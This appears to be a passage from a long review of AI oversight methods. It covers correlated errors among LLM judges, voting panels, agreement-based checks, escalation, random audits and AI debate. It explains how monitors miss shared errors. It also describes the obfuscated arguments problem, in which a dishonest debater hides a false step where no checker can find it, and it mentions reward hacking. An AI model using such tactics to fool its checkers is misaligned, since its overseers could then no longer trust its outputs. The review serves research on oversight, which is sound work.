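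Two of the sets were also poor tests of voting. One asked about events that happened after the models' training, and every rule scored about 50%. Independent voters who were guessing would have scored the same, so this result is little evidence for or against shared mistakes. The other set consisted of 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which the models were right only 10–28% of the time, far below chance. The exam's compilers had rejected questions that leading models could answer. With only two possible answers, this favours questions on which models lean towards the wrong one, and a majority vote then lowers accuracy further.

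### Shared data, similar training and answer formats

AI companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so a falsehood that is common online can reach all the models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) suspect that models have also converged through similar architectures and perhaps through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

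Kim and colleagues found some support for these explanations. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. Models may also be linked in ways that aren't public. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

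Whether two models make the same mistakes could depend more on how accurate they are than on whether they come from the same company. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company added only 2 points.

Choosing judges from different companies therefore helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

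*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested the same idea with 15 open models that judged fixed claims as true or false. Linear probes were used to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

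A lower correlation can make so little difference because each checker's own error rate matters too. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both, and if the correlation is 0.26, 8.2% do. But if the checker from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 25%, 9.5% get past both even at the lower correlation.

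Gorbett and colleagues also found that the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers. The overlap therefore does not arise only when a model puts its judgement into words. Training the probes on the same labelled claims explained only a small part of the correlation.

The format of a question can also produce agreement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, so knowledge could not help, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with kappa scores as high as 0.35. Kappa allows for a model's general preference for one letter, so the models must have responded to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by tending to choose a letter that appears in the string. The experiment shows that models share habits unrelated to facts, but it doesn't measure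 how many real mistakes those habits cause.

Kohli's judges seem to have shared a tendency of this kind. On 26 of the 51 pairs that all nine got wrong, the panel chose "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of the full sample. The wording of the prompt probably didn't cause this, because rewording it or changing the order of the labels left the effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced that number to 1.94, apparently because it led them to make the same mistakes more often.

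### Judges that favour models like themselves

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity called CAPA that allows for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If the models actually agree on 88% of the questions, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns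 to every option, not just its final choice.

Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges assess free-form answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

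A judge without an answer key accepts answers that it would have given itself, even when they are wrong, so this bias need not be favouritism. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those related to it, and underrated more accurate ones, as Dorner and colleagues' argument about weak judges predicts. Excluding a model from judging its own answers therefore removes only part of the bias.

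Stronger models also make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those from other developers in its group. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so they do not explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not appear to be enough to avoid it.

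Part of the trend may have a less worrying explanation. A better model rules out the implausible options, so its remaining mistakes fall on the plausible ones. CAPA assumes all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, so two strong models would look more similar even if they had been trained on entirely different data. To find the cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

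Two stronger models can make fewer shared mistakes than two weaker ones, yet catch a smaller fraction of each other's errors. Suppose two weaker models are independent, are each right 60% of the time, and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options. They give the same wrong answer to about 5% of questions. Now suppose two stronger models are each right 90% of the time, are both wrong on 5% of questions, and give the same wrong answer on four fifths of those, or 4% of all questions. If one model in each pair checks the other, the weaker checker repeats 13% of the other model's mistakes, while the stronger checker repeats 40%.

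### Why some panels do better

Some studies report much better results for panels, partly because they compare them with a different baseline. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing GPT-4 as a judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. The table shows the panel's agreement with human graders on three sets of questions, measured by kappa.

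| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 but was about as good as its own best member. That member was Haiku on two sets and Command R on the other, so the panel was still useful to someone who did not know which judge to choose. Kohli writes that this study compared the panel with the average judge, but the study's tables list every judge separately. Kohli's own panel also roughly matched its best member on the main test, so the two studies differ less on this point than they seem to. The comparison with GPT-4 depended partly on the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

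The judges in this study also had an easier job, because they could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. A false belief that all three shared would therefore do little harm. Their biases differed, however, and a panel can dilute a bias that only one member has. On one dataset, each model received its most generous score from itself.

Panels also help when one judge fails in a way the others do not. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, point out that software may record a zero if a judge's output is unreadable. If two judges give an answer 4 and the third judge's unreadable output is recorded as zero, the average is 2.7. They recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores, which here is 4. Using the geometric median, three judges with 38 billion parameters in total beat a single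 judge with 675 billion in a test with 30% artificial corruption. Natural failures were much rarer, with unreadable outputs averaging 0.6% and 3.4% on two of the datasets. The median offers no protection if most judges give the same wrong score.

Mixing strong and weak models can cancel out the benefit of diversity. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote did worse than the panel's best member, by 10 points on average on hard questions and by 2 on easier ones. But when Chen used six models of similar accuracy, panels of three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average, though on MATH-500 the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. A plain average also helped the evenly matched judges in Lee and colleagues' olympiad test.

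Checkers are also more likely to make the same mistake when there are few possible wrong answers. Suppose four of ten models answer a question correctly. If the question is yes/no, the other six all give the same wrong answer and outvote them. If the answer is a number and the six make different mistakes, the correct answer wins with four votes. A correct minority can win only if the wrong votes are split. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that, when the most common answer was wrong, a single value made up 65–87% of the wrong answers on MATH, but only 20–63% on the harder AIME problems.

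Taking the most common answer involves no verification, yet it beat a single answer in the experiments on Weaver, which included mathematics. Mistakes scattered across different wrong answers explain this gain better than the argument that extra samples help in mathematics because a program can verify the answers. Liu's jury also benefited from this scatter, since its members all gave the same wrong answer far less often on MATH-500 than on the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro.

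Choosing among candidates, as Weaver does, also tolerates more checker errors than voting on a single claim. If 50 of 100 candidate answers are correct, the panel can wrongly reject 49 of them and still succeed, provided the remaining one gets the highest score. When the panel votes on one claim, no other correct candidate can make up for a wrong verdict.

A developer may be able to choose models that fail differently without testing them on labelled questions. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well each pair of answers compressed together. Two texts that share many sequences compress into less space than two unrelated ones. They compared the results with those for scrambled versions of the same texts to remove the effects of length and character frequency. Models whose answers shared less structure were somewhat less likely to choose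 the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, even after the researchers controlled for ability and similarity in meaning.

Under a majority vote, panels of five models chosen for diversity by this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of equally capable models. They gave 72.4 correct answers instead of 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. Choosing for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. The comparison was with other panels, so it does not show that a diverse panel would beat its best member.

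## What agreement and disagreement between checkers reveal

Without an answer key, a developer can see where a panel of checkers disagrees but not which verdicts are wrong. Many systems therefore accept an answer when the checkers agree and recheck it when they don't. But checkers can also agree because they share a mistake, so developers have to measure how reliable agreement is for each model and each kind of question.

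### How much agreement is worth

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares the share of a model's samples that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. It uses 265,000 answers collected by 53 people in a graduate computer science course, who put questions to three sizes of GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, which offers four options, and others from the AIME mathematics competition, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

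The rank correlation between the two was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the same model and prompt, it was always higher on AIME than on GPQA, as one would expect because AIME questions have more possible wrong answers.

The table shows what agreement was worth on GPQA. The last column follows from the others and each model's overall accuracy.

| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Right at that level | Right below it |
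|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most often, yet 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, so a rule that accepted them automatically would have been wrong almost half the time.

Ding calls GPT-4.1 the frontier model, which it no longer is. In a smaller check with 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them. Of those answers, 36% were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet answered only about two more questions correctly overall, so this is weak evidence that the most consistent model is less accurate. Some GPQA questions also seem to have faulty answer keys.

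Most of the wrong agreement seems to arise because a model tends to repeat the same wrong answer when it is asked a question many times. If it has a 70% chance of choosing a particular wrong option each time, about 35 of 50 independent samples will contain that option. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They estimated how often a model chose each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent samples using those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong GPQA results and 59–78% on AIME.

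The same level of agreement can indicate quite different accuracy on another test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 75 of 77 questions correctly on an American law school admission test, and that leading models repeated their few errors in all five samples. Unanimous answers were therefore nearly always right, but only because nearly all answers were right, and disagreement did not identify the errors. To calibrate agreement, a developer can label a few hundred answers as right or wrong, group them by level of agreement and count the right answers in each group.

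Agreement is more dependable for saving computing power. Ding found that stopping once a consensus emerged cut the number of samples by 60% with no loss of accuracy.

### Disputed claims and agreed ones

Long pieces of work contain many separate claims, and several attempts at the same task may agree on some and differ on others. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. They used the benchmark's grading criteria to pick out 1,692 claims. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of these, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. On the other 775, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time. Those percentages imply roughly the following numbers:

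| | Claims |
|---|---|
| All agree and are right | 610 |
| All agree and are wrong | 310 |
| Attempts differ, and the most common value is right | 360 |
| Attempts differ, and only a less common value is right | 210 |
| Attempts differ, and none is right | 200 |

A majority vote would get about 57% of the claims right. Perfect selection would raise that to about 70% by recovering the 210 right values that voting discards, but it could not fix the 310 errors on which all ten attempts agreed. Some of these errors are omissions, because the analysis counted it as agreement when all ten attempts left something out.

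VeriHarness checks the claims on which attempts disagree separately from the claims they share. It uses the same model that produced the work, but gives it access to the source files. In the paper's example, a task asks for a company's revenue. Two attempts report 100 million from a draft and one reports 120 million from the final report, while all three give the currency as dollars. A *disagreement resolver* looks for evidence to decide between the competing values. It checks the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and settles on 120 million. A *consensus challenger* tries to disprove the claims that all the attempts share, and finds from the source file that the currency should be euros. The model then starts afresh with both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

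The table gives average scores over five benchmarks of office and programming work:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Plain agent with the same tools, selecting and revising | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without its library of checks | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Full VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |
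| Best of the ten attempts, chosen by the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

With Opus, the resolver alone raised the score to 54.3 and the challenger alone to 52.6, so each found errors that the other missed. But without the library of checks, dividing the work between them beats a plain agent by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The library adds about two more points. It contains written advice on errors that occur in particular documents, such as a growth rate that covers different years from those in its label.

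People wrote the library after studying failures on development tasks, and the scores in the table cover the full benchmarks, including those tasks, so part of the gain might not carry over to new tasks. In a separate, more reassuring test, Zhang and colleagues had Opus build its own library from failures on some tasks and then tested it on others. Scores were 11.0 points higher than without a library on one benchmark and 5.7 points higher on another.

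Claims that the attempts agreed on were still harder to check than disputed ones, because they could be wrong in many ways and there was no disagreement to show the checker where to look. The challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right, but it also approved errors that the attempts shared. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct earlier step and the mistake was in a later one.

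### A second model's surprise

A developer can also detect disagreement without asking the second model for an answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first one's answer and record the probability it would have given each token, or fragment of text. If the answer has *m* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, their main measure is

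cross-model perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)⁻¹ᐟᵐ.

Suppose an answer has two tokens. If the second model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.2. If it instead gives the second token a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is about 10.5, and the answer should be checked again. A related metric, *cross-model entropy*, measures the uncertainty in the second model's predictions at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose.

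Gorbett and Jana scored these measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored only 0.62. The score there rose to about 0.90 when the second model solved the problems itself and the two models' answers were compared, but this takes much more computing power.

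On MMLU, the perplexity signal was no better when the second model was much more accurate than the first. Gorbett and Jana conclude that a model of similar size from another family is enough, because different families make different confident mistakes. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, a stronger second model did help. The average score was 0.78 for pairs with a large accuracy gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. A model that has learned a fact will give a wrong answer a low probability, but a model that hasn't is less likely to.

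The evidence for relying on a peer is limited. In the best MMLU example, OLMo and Qwen both had 7 billion parameters, but Qwen was much more accurate, answering 72% of questions correctly to OLMo's 56%. In every pair the study tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Goel and colleagues found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. The measures can be computed without labels, but choosing how much surprise should trigger a review still requires them.

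### Accepting confident verdicts and passing on the rest

*Escalation* means accepting a checker's verdict when its confidence is high and passing the item to a person or a stronger checker when it isn't. The cut-off is hard to choose because models are often overconfident.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the confidence threshold for accepting a judge's verdict in a way that comes with a guarantee about how often accepted verdicts match human preferences. Each judge is a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. To estimate a judge's confidence, the method prompts it several times, each time with examples of different people's preferences, and measures how far the results agree. A cheap judge evaluates each pair first. If its confidence is below the threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if the last judge's confidence is also too low,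 the system gives no verdict.

The guarantee comes from a set of pairs that people have already labelled, usually 500. Suppose the developer wants accepted verdicts to match the human majority at least 90% of the time. At a strict cut-off, the judge accepts 100 of the labelled pairs and gets 4 wrong. Allowing for sampling error, the developer can be 90% sure that the true error rate is below about 8%, so this cut-off passes. At a looser cut-off, the judge accepts 200 and gets 16 wrong. The measured error rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be 11%, so this cut-off fails. The method starts with the strictest cut-off and loosens it until a cut-off fails.

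On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. Jung and colleagues' system, with a target of 80% agreement, reached 80.2% at about a fifth of the cost, but left 22% of the pairs undecided. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, it left 44% undecided. It met that target in 91% of 1,000 trials, in line with its guarantee of meeting the target 90% of the time.

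The guarantee holds on average across accepted verdicts, not for each one, and it assumes that new items resemble the labelled ones. It is also a guarantee of agreement with people, not of correctness, so a judge can meet its target by choosing a persuasive wrong answer if most people prefer that answer.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with newer models. JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, judged each case first, and uncertain cases went to GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per verdict. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the system escalated 31% and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On 570 harder pairs, it had to escalate 74% to match GPT-6's accuracy, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

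Escalation worked because GPT-6 was better on the cases where JEV was unsure. But on the 2,332 items where JEV was completely confident, the two were right or wrong together on all but 2, so escalating those items would have corrected at most 2 of JEV's roughly 50 errors. Some of these may not be errors. When a person re-examined 26 factual items that both judges had apparently got wrong, the evidence did not support the official label in 24 of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same overlap in a sample of 84 confident errors, where three other judges each repeated 80 or 81. Ambiguous labels cannot explain all of these, because physicians had agreed unanimously on 11 of the 12 labels for the medical questions.

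Checkers can also be highly confident when they are not much better than guessing. When judging general responses with no source to check them against, JEV matched human labels 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 91%, and GPT-5.4 matched them 56.0% of the time with an average confidence of 96%. A rule that escalates low-confidence judgments would have escalated few of these cases.

Passing a case to another checker helps only if that checker is better at it. When Ding sent low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1, accuracy was at most 36%, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini was used for every question. People can be the better checkers on some items. In fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* found that using the AI's confidence to choose between human and AI ratings beat using either alone, but Shi and colleagues' automatic rules for a similar choice did not produce this benefit.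 What the person sees also matters. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much, while showing only the search results and evidence led them to trust it more appropriately.

### When one more vote can change the result

One way to diversify a panel of similar judges is to replace one judge's vote with a different kind of evidence, such as a software test. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) shows that this can change the panel's decision only when the vote is nearly split. If seven judges vote 5–2 to accept a program, changing one vote makes it at closest 4–3, and the panel still accepts. Only a 4–3 decision can be reversed, and Shu calls such votes *pivotal*.

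Shu had seven LLM judges assess 3,241 programs, then replaced one vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. The panel was wrong on 569 programs. It was wrong more often when the vote was close, but only 199 of the errors came from 4–3 votes. Replacing one vote could not correct the other 370, because at least five judges had voted for the wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy |
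|---|---|
| Panel of seven | 82.4% |
| Test replaces a randomly chosen judge | 84.3% |
| Test replaces a judge on the majority side | 85.6% |
| Best single judge | 87.2% |
| Test alone | 87.6% |

A developer who must keep the panel can have the test replace a vote only on the 16% of programs with a 4–3 vote and get the same verdicts as if it replaced one on every program. This saves time when the extra check is slow, but here a test took 0.05 seconds and a judge nearly six. Even a perfect extra vote would have raised accuracy only to 88.6%, by correcting all 199 pivotal errors.

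The limit comes from giving the test a single vote. In this experiment, a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, so any program that failed the smaller set was certainly wrong. If a failed test overruled the panel, it would catch some wrong programs that all seven judges had approved, without rejecting any correct ones. Strong evidence from outside the panel can correct unanimous errors if the rule for combining verdicts lets it override the judges.

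### Unanimous errors and random audits

Sending every dispute to an expert has a similar limit. Suppose three checkers assess 10,000 answers:

| | Answers | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 8,000 | 400 |
| They disagree | 2,000 | 600 |

An expert who reviews all 2,000 disputes and makes no mistakes corrects 600 verdicts, which raises accuracy from 90% to 96%. The 400 unanimous errors remain because the expert reviews only disputes. Such a reviewer would also never have seen the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong. The expert's records show that the panel was wrong on 30% of disputed answers, but they can't be used to tell how often it was wrong when it agreed.

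To estimate the number of unanimous errors, the expert can check a random sample of the 8,000 agreed answers. If she checks 200 and finds 10 wrong verdicts, the estimated error rate is 5%, or 400 errors in total. Because the sample is small, the true number probably lies between about 190 and 720. Checking 800 and finding 40 would narrow that range to between 290 and 540. If she checked 200 and found none, there could still be about 120 errors among the 8,000.

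The audit corrects only the errors in the sample, but it shows whether the panel's agreement is reliable enough for the purpose. If it isn't, those errors may share a pattern that a new check could detect.

The sample has to be random for an audit to estimate how often the panel is wrong. The human review in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) targeted certain cases to find out why judges seemed to raise false alarms, so, as the paper notes, it cannot estimate how common false alarms are. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a random audit of 272 automated verdicts, a fifth of the total, in which reviewers agreed with 261. But the reviewers compared their judgement with the recorded verdicts, and experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may miss errors when they start from an AI's answer. Auditors can avoid this problem by judging the answer before they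 see the panel's verdict, but if they share a mistaken belief with the panel, the audit will still underestimate the panel's errors.

### When no single answer is right

Some questions, such as whether a document captures a company's culture well, may have no single right answer, and disagreement among people is a clue to which ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided people, and interprets this as a sign that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous. Jung and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind. People agreed with the majority preference 82% of the time on pairs where the system gave no verdict, and 90% on the others. But a hard question with one right answer can also divide both people and models, so shared disagreement does not prove that a question is ambiguous.

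Rhodes suggests also checking the models' confidence, since they should all be unsure about a rule if it is ambiguous. On the disputed regulatory conditions, they confidently gave opposite labels. Rhodes takes this as a sign that the models are unreliable, while accepting that some of the conditions have no right label. But confidence is a doubtful guide here, because Li and colleagues' judges were very confident where they did little better than guessing.

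Reducing people's labels to a single majority label can make an LLM judge look better than it is. Suppose three people split two to one on every item. Any two of them agree only a third of the time on average, but each matches the majority label two thirds of the time on average. If a model matches the majority label 60% of the time, comparing that rate with how often two people agree makes the model seem far better than people, although it matches the label less often than they do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters of software documentation disagreed, evaluations using pooled labels often made LLM judges appear to match or surpass them.

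Agreement can also hide that a question has several acceptable answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), LLM judges wrongly rejected 25–29% of valid alternative solutions to riddles, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had labelled simply as correct. The two judges shared about two thirds of their errors, so a second judge would often have confirmed a wrong rejection. An answer key that lists every acceptable solution would help here. For questions of taste or policy, a stronger checker can only add another opinion, so the developer has to either decide whose judgement should count or report how opinion divides.

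## Breaking a claim into parts that a weaker judge can check

Most of the checkers discussed so far judge whole answers. When an answer is too long or too difficult for a judge to check as a whole, she may still be able to check one small part, provided she knows which part matters. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second model is meant to find that part.

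### How a dispute narrows

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate about a change to a computer program that is too large for the judge to read:

1. The first model submits the change.
2. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. The first model traces the function step by step to defend the value.
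4. The opponent disputes a single step, which calls a library function, and argues that the library behaves differently.
5. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the production system runs another version.

The judge now only has to look up which version the production system runs. She does not need to understand the rest of the program.

A dispute can quickly narrow to a single step that the judge can check. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with about a million steps, and in each round the opponent picks the half of the remaining steps that it says contains an error. After 20 rounds, one step is left. If the answer is wrong, an opponent that can locate the error will lead the judge to it. If every step is correct, the opponent loses wherever it points. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many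 bits of the debate she has to inspect, and concludes that a few judgements can be enough even for complex tasks.

The judge still has to get the last step right, with little context. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

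Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues alone for an answer and the judge can question the model. A person who asks a chatbot to justify its answer is in much the same position as the judge. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison in 2023, with a consultant that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### Experiments up to 2024

Early results on debate were mixed, according to the history in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates about a story did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues then let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, and judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy. Many errors in consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

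In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again with a story hidden from the judges. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Persuasive skill had the opposite effect in consultancy, where Recchia and colleagues note that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

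Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate the same year on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take these results to suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. Supplying missing evidence is useful, but it is different from helping a judge assess an argument she can already read.

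### Newer results with people and models as judges

Two later studies found that debate helped people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

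| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The 16-point rise in the first row probably overstates what debate adds, because that group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards it was 9 points ahead of the consultancy group. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so this difference could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that change, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

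Voting did not significantly help the AI judges, even in larger panels. When panel members were alike and discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the opposite was true.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, a model proposes its own answer and a critic can agree or disagree. They compared this with consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer without a critic. Neither method forces a model to argue for something it considers false. The score in the table, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

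| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

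In the three pairs that gained, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. The gap in problem-solving ability alone would not have predicted which pairs gained, since the programming pair with the widest gap gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

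They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and that one critique gave almost all the benefit. This supports giving a judge an objection to check, but it is little evidence about the narrowing over many rounds that makes debate attractive in theory. It is also unclear how far the benefit extends, because Engels and colleagues' estimate for Debate across a wide gap in ability was barely above chance.

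*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that no frontier laboratory is documented as using such protocols in production, and these studies are consistent with that, though companies do not publish everything about how they train their models. The nearest case is Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini model through debate, but this was an experiment on mathematics problems with known answers. Laboratories do use simpler automated checks, such as the automatic reviews that *Comprehension Audits* describes among Anthropic's safeguards for AI-written code.

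### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate works as intended only if the honest side can find the error in the dishonest side's argument. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can tell which part is false.

Suppose a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes. A standard test can quickly show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and asserts of each one that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten assertions is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, which is practically impossible. If the opponent guesses, it has one chance in ten of choosing the right range. The dishonest debater then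 divides the chosen range into ten more. After three rounds, there is one chance in a thousand that the remaining range contains the factor, and that range is still far too large to search.

Here the judge could settle the question by running the test herself, but most questions have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. The judge cannot reject every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because nobody would find a flaw in a correct argument either.

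An earlier protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, requires the debater to write out the complete argument in enough detail for a person to check any part. This prevents obfuscation but loses much of the saving. In the programming example, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone had questioned it.

### Prover-estimator debate

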